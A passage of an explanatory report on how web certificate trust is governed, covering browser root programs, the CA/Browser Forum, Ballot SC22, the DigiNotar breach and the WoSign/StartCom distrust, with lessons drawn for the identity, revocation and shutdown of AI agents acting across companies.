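# Who controls identity and shutdown for AI agents that act across companies: lessons from web certificates

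## How browsers, certificate authorities and auditors came to share control of web trust

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling online services or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or company that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. When an agent deals with a company other than its operator, both sides need someone to vouch that a stranger is who it claims to be, as websites and their visitors have since the 1990s.

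Suppose a furniture maker's agent orders 40,000 hinges from a foreign supplier that has never done business with the company. The supplier's order system receives a message with the furniture maker's name and a promise of payment. The supplier needs someone to vouch that the message comes from the furniture maker's agent and not from a thief's program. If the agent malfunctions and repeats the order every ten minutes, the supplier can refuse its messages, the furniture maker can stop the program, and whoever vouched for the agent can withdraw that assurance, but none of these actions triggers the others.

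On the web, three groups share the job of vouching for websites. Certificate authorities (CAs) check who controls a website's name, auditors check the CAs, and browser makers decide which CAs their software will accept. This division arose without a treaty, from a commercial quarrel, some bad security failures and browser makers' control over their own software. Its scale makes it the obvious precedent for AI agents. *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller), a study based on ten years of meeting records and on interviews with participants, estimates that the system now serves billions of users and millions of websites.

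### How a browser checks a website

When someone opens a shop's website over an encrypted connection, the shop's server sends the browser a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, in this case the shop's domain. The server keeps the matching private key secret. Anyone with the public key can verify signatures made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

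The browser checks that the name on the certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired. It also makes the server prove that it holds the private key, so someone who copies only the certificate cannot impersonate the site. Then it verifies the signature of the CA that issued the certificate. An intermediate CA usually signs the certificate, so the browser needs another certificate, in which a higher CA vouches for the intermediate's key. There may be several such links. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the root CA signed for itself.

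Anyone can sign a certificate for themselves, so that last signature proves nothing. The browser therefore checks whether the root appears in its root store, the list of CA trust roots that a browser or operating system accepts. A trust root is a key or body that others trust without further proof, and from which they derive all other trust. The page loads if the chain leads to a root on the list; otherwise, the user gets a warning.

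The main weakness of the design is that nearly every root on the list can vouch for nearly every domain name. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who compromises a single root can impersonate almost any site. Even a site that bought its certificate from the most careful CA is exposed if another CA is careless. The choice of which CAs go on the list therefore matters more than the cryptography.

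Few organisations make that choice. Ma and colleagues took the 200 most common client programs in a ten-minute sample of traffic at a large content delivery network and collected root stores for 77% of them. Hundreds of programs got their root stores from about a dozen providers, which drew on three root programs, run by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. A root program is the team and rules by which a browser or operating system maker decides which CAs to admit to its root store, keep there or remove. Google has since started a fourth, for Chrome. Linux distributions, Android and the server software Node.js copied Mozilla's list, in some cases almost two years late. That lag matters for agents because much of the traffic between companies' software never passes through a browser.

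The essay *From Chains to Trees* distinguishes two structures in the web's certificate system. One is the graph of signatures that software can follow. The other is a hierarchy of accountability, which explains why a relying party (whoever accepts a certificate and acts on it) accepts an authority and when it stops doing so.

### Identity, permission and shutdown

A certificate links a key to a name, and certificate types differ in how much the CA checks before issuing one. For a domain-validated (DV) certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by sending a verification message to it. For an organisation-validated (OV) certificate, the CA also checks which organisation runs the site, and for an extended-validation (EV) certificate, it checks further facts about the business. None of the three shows that whoever runs the site is honest or solvent.

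A certificate also does not grant permission. A suitable certificate could show the hinge supplier that the order came from a program holding the furniture maker's key, but web certificates have no place to record whether the furniture maker allowed that program to pay for 40,000 hinges. Websites that ask visitors for certificates already decide permission separately. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Chrome passes a visitor's certificate to the server, which applies whatever policy its owner has chosen.

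Web certificates offer even less control over shutdown, meaning the stopping of an agent's running process. A CA can revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires. A root program can distrust a CA by refusing its certificates, wholly or from a set date. In both cases the web server keeps running. Visitors see a warning and most turn away, which Srivastava and colleagues call the system's only real means of punishing bad actors. An agent that loses its certificate would likewise keep running, and could keep acting wherever nobody checks the certificate or where it holds a second credential. An operator who stops the process leaves the credential valid, so a thief who has copied the private key can go on using it.

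### Ten years without common rules

According to Srivastava and colleagues, CAs issued certificates under almost no common rules from 1995 to 2005. Each extra certificate cost next to nothing to produce, and the early sellers did very well. Then GeoTrust and GoDaddy began to sell cheap DV certificates, and the business shifted to high volumes and thin margins. The older CAs complained, with some justification, of a race to the bottom in which sellers put quantity before security, though they also had an obvious interest in saying so.

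Comodo, one of the larger CAs, called its competitors and the browser makers to a meeting in New York. *It all happened 10 years ago*, Roylance's 2015 anniversary message to fellow members, dates the meeting to 17 May 2005. One participant told Srivastava and colleagues that the aim was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". Under this plan, the browser makers would require organisation validation for every publicly trusted certificate. So even the CAs that wanted stricter rules assumed that only browsers could enforce them.

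The founders' plan to get rid of DV certificates failed, but their meeting turned into a standing group, the CA/Browser Forum. According to its own short history (CA/Browser Forum, 2013), the group adopted guidelines in June 2007 for EV certificates, a new and more thoroughly checked product. Cheap DV certificates stayed in use and are now the web's ordinary certificate. In January 2023 Srivastava and colleagues sampled a million web addresses, obtained certificate details from 487,476 of them, and traced 62% of the certificates to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues DV certificates for free.

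Rules for ordinary certificates took longer. Around 2010 academic critics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published damaging accounts of CA practice, and in April 2011 the Forum put a draft of common minimum rules out for comment. That September the public learned of a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Drafting was already under way, but the scandal seems to have pushed the Forum to finish. In November 2011 it completed version 1.0 of the Baseline Requirements, the common minimum rules for publicly trusted certificates, which took effect on 1 July 2012. They cover how a CA verifies identity, what a certificate contains, how large its keys are, when the CA must revoke it, and how auditors examine the CA. Written bylaws, drafted by a lawyer at GeoTrust, followed on 23 November 2012. Under the CA/Browser Forum (2012) bylaws, a ballot counted only if more than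 half of the active members took part.

### Who holds which power

| Power | Holder | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the common rules | CAs and browser makers, who vote in the Forum as two classes | Each class can block the other |
| Issuing and revoking certificates | CAs | Baseline Requirements, audits, root programs |
| Auditing CAs | Qualified auditors, under WebTrust or ETSI criteria | Auditors report but cannot exclude |
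| Paying the auditor | The CA under audit | Root programs read the reports |
| Excluding a CA | Each root program, for its own software | The websites that would stop working for its own users |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* give it no corporate status and "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A ballot needs a proposer and two endorsers from other member organisations, followed by at least seven days of discussion and seven days of voting. It passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and 50% plus one of those cast by "certificate consumers", the makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates. The Forum's Baseline Requirements bind certificate authorities only because root programs make compliance a condition of entry.

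At the start of December 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group*, which writes the rules for website certificates, listed 54 certificate authorities (CAs) and 10 certificate consumers. Srivastava and colleagues counted 55 and 11 in the Forum in 2023, so the balance has hardly changed. The Forum-wide list, the CA/Browser Forum's *Members*, has 13 certificate consumers because it includes makers of email software. The current figures are a little uncertain because members have had to sign a new intellectual-property agreement. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-08-13 Minutes of the Forum* (2026) record that several CA owners had dropped off the list, many because they no longer intend to issue publicly trusted certificates. The minutes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Forum* show that in September officers still had to remove non-signers from the website.

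The CA/Browser Forum's *Information for Potential Members* requires an organisation that votes as a CA to have a current audit and to issue certificates that at least one certificate consumer, such as a browser maker, treats as valid. A CA that every browser maker had dropped would therefore no longer qualify to vote on the rules. A company that runs both a CA and a browser, as Google does, must join as one or the other, and Google has joined as a certificate consumer.

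Auditors have no vote. They use two sets of standards. WebTrust is the accounting profession's set, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, represents it in the Forum. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes the other, with checklists that run to 395 controls. An auditor reports on a period that has already passed, normally once a year. In *MRSP 3.1*, a drafting discussion of Mozilla's policy, the root program term "continuous audit coverage" means that no gap separates one audited period from the next, not that anyone monitors certificate authorities between audits.

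CAs commission and pay for their own audits, although root programs rely heavily on the reports. One person interviewed by Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of audits at up to $150,000 a year, excluding infrastructure and evidence collection. Because CAs hire them, auditors have a reason to keep the CAs happy, as financial auditors do with the companies that hire them. The main check on this incentive is that a report has value only while root programs accept it.

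Each root program decides which CAs to exclude and sets its own terms. Google makes decisions about Chrome's root store at its "sole discretion". Its current policy, of 5 February 2026, requires CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements and adds further rules. From March 2027, CAs must be able to issue and renew every type of website certificate automatically. From September 2027, Chrome will hold at most two roots per CA owner. It is also phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Google says it has no power to grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, so a root program can set stricter rules for its own users but cannot relax the shared minimum for everyone.

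One of these rules directly affects agents. Google wants the roots in Chrome's store to be used only to identify websites to visitors, and certificates that websites obtain under those roots from 15 March 2027 may name no other purpose. An agent that calls a supplier's system is in the visitor's position, so its operator will need a certificate from some other root to identify it.

When Google wants to stop accepting a root, it usually sets a cut-off date. Chrome keeps accepting certificates from before that date until they expire and rejects later ones. It tells them apart using Certificate Transparency, a set of public, append-only logs of issued certificates that anyone can search. In July 2026, according to an incident report in Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), Google notified the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that certificates under one of its roots broke the single-purpose rule, and announced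 a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional decided not to ask for an exemption. The Forum did not vote on the cut-off, and Google did not need it to.

Mozilla works more openly. It appoints a named owner and peers to decide on CAs, and changes its policy only after public consultation. Version 3.1 of the policy, in force since 1 July 2026, aims to make CA operations easier to understand and audit, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). By July 2027, each CA's published account of its practices must be specific enough for an outsider to test. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* also lists clearer duties for a CA that changes owner. The root programs keep their records on CAs in a shared register, the Common CA Database (CCADB). The current CCADB (2026) policy follows the same pattern as the rest of the system, setting common rules and leaving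 each program free to add stricter ones.

### Ballot SC22: a vote that changed nothing

In 2019 a website certificate could last 825 days, and a CA could issue it based on a check of the website's details that was already 825 days old. A mistake in checking, or a misreading of the rules, could therefore persist for four and a half years. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting both periods to roughly a year, and Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed the proposal.

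The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) argued for shorter certificate lifetimes largely because the standard ways of publishing which certificates had been revoked did not work at the scale of the internet. That left expiry as the dependable way to get rid of a bad certificate. The ballot also argued that domains change hands while the previous owner's certificates are still valid, and that shorter lifetimes would make it less useful for CAs to backdate certificates to escape deadlines, as some past and present Forum members had done.

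Entrust Datacard, a CA, voted no. Its reasons, given by Bailey (2019) in *Ballot SC22*, were that the security problems were hypothetical and that nobody had produced a thorough analysis showing the change was worth its cost. Bailey also cited the CAs' polls of their customers. Of the DigiCert customers who replied, 81% opposed the ballot and 70% used no automation to replace certificates, so for that 70% a shorter lifetime meant more manual work. These polls deserve some suspicion because the CAs had a stake in the answer. Opera voted yes, but its representative did not dispute the basic finding. Josefowitz (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, had no doubt that the change would be "vastly unpopular" with website operators, and so thought surveys would add little.

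So did every other certificate consumer that voted: Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Chinese browser maker 360, making it seven votes out of seven. Among the CAs, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained. Abstentions do not count, so 35% were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, or 21 votes. (One line in the official notice records the CA threshold as met, but this is a slip, since the same notice records the ballot as failed.) *Ballot SC22* (Helme, 2019) puts turnout at 33 of 52 CAs. DigiCert, whose customers had supplied the most striking number, is not listed among the voters.

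Apple then announced that its own root program would accept only certificates valid for 13 months or less. Mozilla followed, and Google soon after.

The CAs blocked the change to the Baseline Requirements, but certificate lifetimes became shorter anyway. A website wants one certificate that works for all its visitors. Once Apple's devices reject certificates that last longer than 13 months, a two-year certificate is useless to any shop with customers on iPhones, even if the Baseline Requirements permit it. The strictest root program with a large enough share of users therefore sets the limit for everybody. Some CAs had expected shorter lifetimes. In *Voting is Starting on Ballot SC22*, Kemmerer (2019) cast a yes vote for SSL.com and remarked that it was heading that way whatever the outcome.

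The votes may still matter because they show whether the browser makers agree. According to Helme's blog post *Ballot SC22*, the browser makers split on an earlier ballot to shorten certificate lifetimes. Google and Mozilla voted in favour, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained. Let's Encrypt was the only CA in support. In 2017 the Forum settled on 825 days with no votes against. By 2019 the browser makers agreed, and only then did one of them act alone. A root program that imposes a rule its rivals reject risks warnings that appear only in its own browser, and users may well blame the browser. The 2019 ballot failed, but it had put on record that no browser maker would object.

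People inside the system disagree about how unevenly power is split between browsers and CAs. Of the eleven interviewees whose views Srivastava and colleagues report on this point, three thought the two had an equal say, and two of those three represented browsers. Four thought browsers were more powerful because they can throw a CA out. Another described the Forum as "a place for the root stores to coordinate their policy" and hear what CAs think of it, which seems about right. Six years after SC22, the Forum voted on a timetable that reduces certificate lifetimes to 47 days. Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, recorded 25 of 30 CA votes in favour. Six of the 25 came from CAs that had voted no in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy. They may have switched because of automation, or because they had learned that voting no had little effect, and the tally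 is consistent with both explanations.

Neither websites nor their visitors had a vote at any stage. A subscriber, the customer to whom a CA issues a certificate, can join the Forum as an "interested party", which allows it to take part in discussions but not to vote. Netflix, Yahoo and several dozen other firms and private individuals have joined the working group on website certificates this way. The CAs claim to speak for subscribers and the browser makers for users, but both also have their own business interests. Srivastava and colleagues say that, on certificate lifetimes, the imbalance arguably let browser makers act for the wider public against the private interests of the CAs. That may be right, but it assumes that shorter lifetimes were worth the extra work, which opponents disputed. The subscribers who had to do that work could make themselves heard only through polls that the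 CAs ran.

### Why rivals cooperate, and why they keep separate lists

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla compete for users, so their cooperation needs explaining. Srivastava and colleagues start from the economic concept of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. Knowledge of which CAs deserve trust meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. A browser maker could keep its list private and advertise it as safer than the rest, but all four publish their lists, write common rules and share the public logs.

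The proposed explanation is that a bad CA does harm well beyond its own customers. CAs sign certificates for one another's keys, so a decision about one root can affect sites that have no visible tie to it. Let's Encrypt's certificates, for example, first worked in browsers because IdenTrust, an established CA, had signed for it, well before its own root was widely accepted. Because such links are so common, a user can hardly avoid a given CA, and a browser maker cannot protect its users just by being careful on its own. Fraud on one site also makes people warier of all the others. Every browser maker therefore benefits when CAs in general behave better. The browser makers are few, each has a lot at stake, and together they control the browser acceptance that every CA needs, so they can easily agree on rules and enforce them.

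According to Srivastava and colleagues, the companies don't run a single root store together because each wants to keep control of the security trade-offs in its own products. Microsoft's list has long been the most permissive, and includes government CAs that the others leave out, such as the Dutch, Saudi and Thai ones. Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using Google's root store on iPhones, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so Google has to accept Apple's choice of CAs there.

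The account predicts that the lists will become shorter and more alike as common rules take hold, and broadly they have. Microsoft's fell from over 300 roots in 2016 to below 250 in 2023, and Apple's from slightly over 200 in 2014 to nearly 150. This support is fairly weak, since mergers among CAs or the cost of audits could produce the same decline. The account also fits the later years better than the beginning. The CAs that called the 2005 meeting were worried about their profit margins and appealed to the common good mainly to make their case. Cooperation did not look much like the joint defence of a shared resource until the browser makers took the lead after 2011.

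It also depends on there being few gatekeepers. Four root programs can settle most questions among themselves because nearly everyone reaches the web through their software. No such software sits between the hinge supplier and the furniture maker's agent. The supplier is one of many relying parties, and it has no list of organizations it trusts to vouch for agents and no staff to compile one. If a company offers to keep that list for suppliers everywhere, it will hold the power that Apple used in 2019.

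## DigiNotar, 2011: an issuer that hid a break-in

In early September 2011 the main browser makers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and by 2011 belonged to an American company, VASCO Data Security International. It issued website certificates under its own root, which browsers accepted worldwide, and "qualified" certificates, which carry the legal weight of a handwritten signature. It also issued certificates that chained to a state-owned root for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system.

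### Six weeks of silence

Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, dated the first traces of the intruder to 17 June. Prins headed Fox-IT, the security company that DigiNotar called in at the end of August, and published these interim findings after less than a week's work. (A cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, mentions possible reconnaissance on 6 June.)

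The full investigation took another year. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the intruder's route. The intruder entered through public web servers, moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the part of the network that held the certificate-issuing servers. That part had no direct internet connection, so the intruder tunnelled in through other hacked machines. DigiNotar kept the issuing servers in a room behind a hand scanner and a PIN lock, but a single username and password opened all of them over the network, and Prins judged the password weak.

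The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. One of that day's certificates was valid for any site directly under google.com, including Gmail. DigiNotar had a daily automated check that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the check had stopped working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, they found 128 certificates that nobody had ordered. DigiNotar revoked them at once, revoked another 129 two days later, hired an outside security firm, and revoked 75 more on 27 July. The next day it found that someone at an Iranian IP address had checked the validity of a false certificate. By the end of July its staff believed they had contained the incident.

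DigiNotar did not warn the browser makers. According to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch state's audit service (Dirkx, 2012), the company did not tell the Dutch government either, although its contract for government certificates required it to report serious incidents.

Use of the false google.com certificate rose steeply from 4 August. Someone was sending Iranian Google users to an impostor's server, probably by planting false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. The impostor's server presented the certificate, which passed ordinary browser checks. Its operator could read the users' email, copy the cookies that kept them logged in, and use their mailboxes to reset their Facebook or Twitter passwords.

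Chrome did reject the certificate, because Google had given it an extra check for Google's own sites. This check, known as pinning, rejects certificates for those sites unless they come from a short list of expected issuers. Google could do this because it made the browser and ran the websites. In the last days of August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, and the story became public.

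Prins counted 531 false certificates, of which 344 named a domain, including those of Facebook, Skype, Twitter, Windows Update, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. The other 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", though Prins believed that they were ordinary certificates and could not sign others. About 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the google.com certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later put the total at 298,140 and Iran's share at 95%. A sample of the addresses outside Iran were mainly VPNs, proxies and exit points of the anonymity network Tor, which people in Iran may well have been using. The number of people is less certain, since an office can share one address and one person can use several.

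### Why revocation could not contain the damage

The victim count comes from DigiNotar's own logs. A browser could check a certificate by sending its serial number to the issuer's status service, which replied "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In line with the technical standard of the time, DigiNotar's service replied "good" by default for serial numbers it had no record of. It had no record of the forged google.com certificate, so browsers at some 300,000 addresses checked the certificate and probably received the reply "good". The surge in queries was in the logs for more than three weeks before anyone acted on it.

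An issuer cannot revoke certificates it has no record of. DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates by the end of July, but Fox-IT eventually found 531, and DigiNotar revoked the most important one only after a victim had posted its details publicly. The true total may be higher, because the intruder had administrator rights on all eight issuing servers, which also stored the logs, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries in such logs are still evidence of a break-in, but their absence doesn't rule one out.

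On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service's default reply from "good" to "revoked" for any serial number not on a list of known valid certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues judged that this effectively revoked any remaining false certificates. Issuers of agent credentials could start from this sensible repair, because "good" is the wrong reply when the hinge supplier queries a credential that the issuer has never recorded.

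The repair still left gaps. Some software never queried the status service, and Internet Explorer 6 could not. Worse, DigiNotar's issuing software may have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, so that only the key differed. A service that looks up serial numbers cannot tell two such certificates apart. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even a genuine one, and that software makers had to drop those authorities. Dropping them works without a list of the certificates DigiNotar signed, because the browser rejects them all.

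### Why Mozilla removed DigiNotar and kept Comodo

Johnathan Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* for removing DigiNotar completely instead of suspending it. DigiNotar had found and revoked false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, although some of them were for Mozilla's add-ons site. The extent of the breach was unknown, because the intruder had issued some certificates without proper logging. Mozilla had also received several reports of attackers using the certificates against real people.

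Nightingale contrasted this with the response of Comodo, the CA that had called the 2005 meeting in New York. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that intruders broke into Comodo's Italian partners in March 2011 and obtained nine certificates, including ones for Google, Microsoft, Skype and Yahoo. Comodo detected the false certificates, contained the damage and told Mozilla immediately, and the two worked together to block them. The same attacker may have been behind both break-ins, since Fox-IT found a script on a DigiNotar server containing a Persian slogan that had also turned up after the Comodo break-in.

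Disclosure was not the only difference between Comodo, which reported its break-in and stayed trusted, and DigiNotar, which hid its own and was removed. Mozilla could block Comodo's nine false certificates because Comodo knew which ones they were, but DigiNotar's records were missing, so removal was the only option. Removing Comodo would also have disrupted many more websites. If DigiNotar had reported the break-in on 19 July, Mozilla might still have removed it, because the number of false certificates would have been just as uncertain. But the warning would have come 16 days before the mass interception began, and that is the best argument for treating silence as a ground for exclusion in its own right.

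It is harder to tell whether the threat of exclusion makes CAs more honest. Commenters on Nightingale's post argued that punishing Comodo would only have taught other CAs to hide their mistakes. Punishing DigiNotar discourages concealment only if hidden break-ins usually come to light, and DigiNotar's came to light because the attackers chose a target that Chrome happened to protect.

Another reader, Ken Dawber, objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, at the expense of many innocent DigiNotar customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, that the decision affected only Mozilla's users, and that keeping DigiNotar would endanger far more people than removing it would harm. His last point is strong. His second is true of each browser maker on its own, but it matters little to a CA that loses all of them within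 days.

Mozilla also told the other CAs in its root store to check their systems for intruders and report back by 16 September. By then, the self-declared Comodo hacker had also claimed to have broken into GlobalSign. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates while it investigated, resumed the following week according to IEEE Spectrum, and kept its place in the root stores.

### The exemption for the Dutch state

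Mozilla's first update after the exposure exempted DigiNotar's PKIoverheid certificates at the Dutch government's request. GOVCERT had advised that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately from its others and that the intruder had not compromised them. On 1 September, Markham (2011) defended the exemption on Mozilla's behalf in *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, saying it was justified and in line with what other browser makers were doing.

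The assurance came from DigiNotar, which had kept quiet about the break-in for six weeks. According to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), DigiNotar told GOVCERT in a conference call on the morning of 30 August that the break-in had affected only its own-brand certificates. The government passed this on to the bodies that used PKIoverheid certificates. On the afternoon of Friday 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. It had no proof that any existed, but the intruder had had full access to the server that issued government certificates, and two serial numbers on it matched no known certificate.

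That night the interior minister withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar and announced that the state was taking over its certificate operations, with VASCO's agreement. The government acted partly because it feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the state's root, including those from other CAs. Mozilla dropped the exemption days after granting it.

Microsoft's plans worried the government more. A block in Windows would affect websites and also the automatic exchange of data between servers, which tax collection, the courts and the police relied on. Microsoft planned to send out the block on Tuesday 6 September, and over the weekend Dutch officials pressed for a delay. Microsoft was reluctant, partly because its competitors were already blocking DigiNotar and it did not want to look less trustworthy. On Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional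 in the Netherlands for a week. It then backed out of a joint press release to avoid giving the impression that a government was steering its security decisions.

The delay allowed more time, but it left Dutch Windows users who did not install the update exposed for another week. It also showed that the Dutch state still needed the consent of American software makers to keep its government certificates working, even though it now ran the CA and owned the root above those certificates.

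### A state that could not change supplier

Dutch officials had not expected any of this, partly because DigiNotar had passed its audits. The most recent audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Dirkx found that every government body involved had relied on the auditor, and that OPTA, the telecoms regulator, had not yet asked for the March report. Fox-IT found unpatched software on DigiNotar's public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

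The government also had no list of the PKIoverheid certificates in use or of the processes that depended on them. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie describes officials gathering this information during the crisis. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and some municipalities were so badly prepared that the government and the municipalities' association formed seven teams of specialists to help them.

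The interior ministry wanted an orderly move to other CAs, but OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration for qualified certificates on 14 September, which obliged DigiNotar to revoke them all. Organisations that depended on the certificates, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* concentrated on how public bodies organised their digital security, and its findings were severe. Computable, a Dutch IT publication, reported in 2012 that the Board found public bodies had never planned for an issuer becoming unreliable. They could not quickly switch to another issuer without endangering essential flows of data, and replacing all the DigiNotar certificates took months. The Board also criticised central government for keeping its distance from PKIoverheid and doing little to check whether issuers followed the rules. A customer with only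 one issuer therefore has a strong reason to plead for delay when that issuer fails, however dangerous the delay may be for everyone else. A company whose agents all hold credentials from one issuer would be in the same position.

The Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012) promised a law requiring organisations in critical sectors to report serious breaches. By then, OPTA was visiting CAs at least once a year, and Logius, the agency in charge of PKIoverheid, was to commission the yearly penetration tests of PKIoverheid issuers itself. To reduce dependence on one issuer, the cabinet suggested that ministries hold certificates from more than one supplier.

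## WoSign and StartCom, 2016: what the auditors missed

WoSign, a Chinese CA, concealed its own misconduct, whereas DigiNotar had concealed an intrusion. In October 2016 Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, an Israeli CA that WoSign had bought without telling the browser makers. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) lists technical and management failures but emphasizes deception most. Both companies' representatives had denied the purchase and the backdating of certificates until Mozilla had enough data to prove them.

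### Backdated certificates

A CA signs a short summary of a certificate, produced by a hash algorithm, rather than the full text. If an attacker can make a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same summary, the CA's signature on the first is also valid for the second. SHA-1, for years the usual hash algorithm, was becoming too weak to prevent this, so the Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016.

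Some companies, especially payment firms with old card terminals, were not ready and could ask for an exception. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay requested eight more SHA-1 certificates, and after a public discussion the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, attended the Forum meeting that discussed the request.

WoSign got round the ban instead. Browsers enforced it by rejecting SHA-1 certificates whose "notBefore" date, when a certificate becomes valid, was in 2016 or later. The CA fills in that date, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the day of signing.

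One of WoSign's certificates, for the domain yffsc.com, had a notBefore date of 19 December 2015. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, it also contained a timestamp from a public certificate log, dated 4 January 2016. The timestamp is part of the text that the CA signs, so WoSign must have signed the certificate after the log produced the timestamp. WoSign therefore signed it at least 15 days after the stated date, and after the ban.

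Only three certificates had proof that strong. Three more had log timestamps from 31 December, which showed backdating but no breach of the ban. For the rest, the investigators relied on patterns described in Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*. They found 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December, in Chinese time. Nearly all the other certificates of this type were dated on working days during office hours, with a dip at lunchtime, which suggests that WoSign's staff approved them by hand. The times on the 62 were spread around the clock, so either staff had worked for 24 hours that Sunday or the date was false.

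A case from Australia suggests why a customer might want such a certificate. The payment processor Tyro had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. Its usual CA had sold it a replacement in May, but the replacement used the newer SHA-256 algorithm. On 8 June a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in a public log. It came from StartCom and was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla thought it more plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate than that Tyro had ordered it six months early, over Christmas, from a CA it had never used.

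WoSign at first admitted misissuing eight certificates and blamed a software bug for six of them. It said the others were ordinary orders from 2015. By November, it had admitted to backdating 64, according to the industry group PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla put the probable total at 67, so the exact number is still uncertain.

### Certificates for other people's domains

Two earlier bugs, unlike the backdating, gave applicants certificates for domains they didn't control. The first let anyone who proved control of a subdomain, such as shop.example.com, also get a certificate for example.com. WoSign said an engineer had reversed a rule that lets a customer who controls a domain also get its "www" version. The bug was dangerous because universities and hosting companies routinely let outsiders run subdomains. The second bug, which was worse, let applicants add any domain after WoSign had finished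 its check. One applicant who had validated netwi.ru added the unrelated mx.idisk.su.

Stephen Schrauger found the problem by accident in June 2015 while applying for a certificate for part of a university's website. He then used his own page on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, to get a certificate for github.com. Mozilla attributed both to the second bug. WoSign revoked the GitHub certificates after a review the next day, because "github" was on its list of high-value names, but did not investigate further. The bugs remained until an unrelated update in August, and WoSign eventually counted 33 misissued certificates. The university certificate was still valid almost a year later. WoSign reported none of this to Mozilla, although Mozilla's policy required it to.

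### The undisclosed purchase of StartCom

Company records showed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through intermediaries in Britain and Hong Kong. Certificate authorities may buy one another, but Mozilla requires them to disclose a change of owner. If Mozilla had not known about the sale and had distrusted only WoSign, WoSign could have kept issuing certificates through StartCom. Ownership also affects voting in the CA/Browser Forum. Gerv Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, pointed out that the Forum's bylaws allow a corporate group only one vote.

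In September 2016 WoSign still described its stake in StartCom as "an equity investment" and said the two companies ran separately, but StartCom's certificates suggested otherwise. From 18 December 2015, their serial numbers had the same numerical quirk as WoSign's. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using WoSign's systems or a copy of them, and treated the two companies as one.

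### How Certificate Transparency works

Most of this evidence came from people with no access to WoSign's offices. Thijs Alkemade of the security firm Computest did much of the research on backdating. Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival CA, had built crt.sh, the search site the investigators used. Both the research and the site depended on Certificate Transparency, which Google developed after the DigiNotar break-in.

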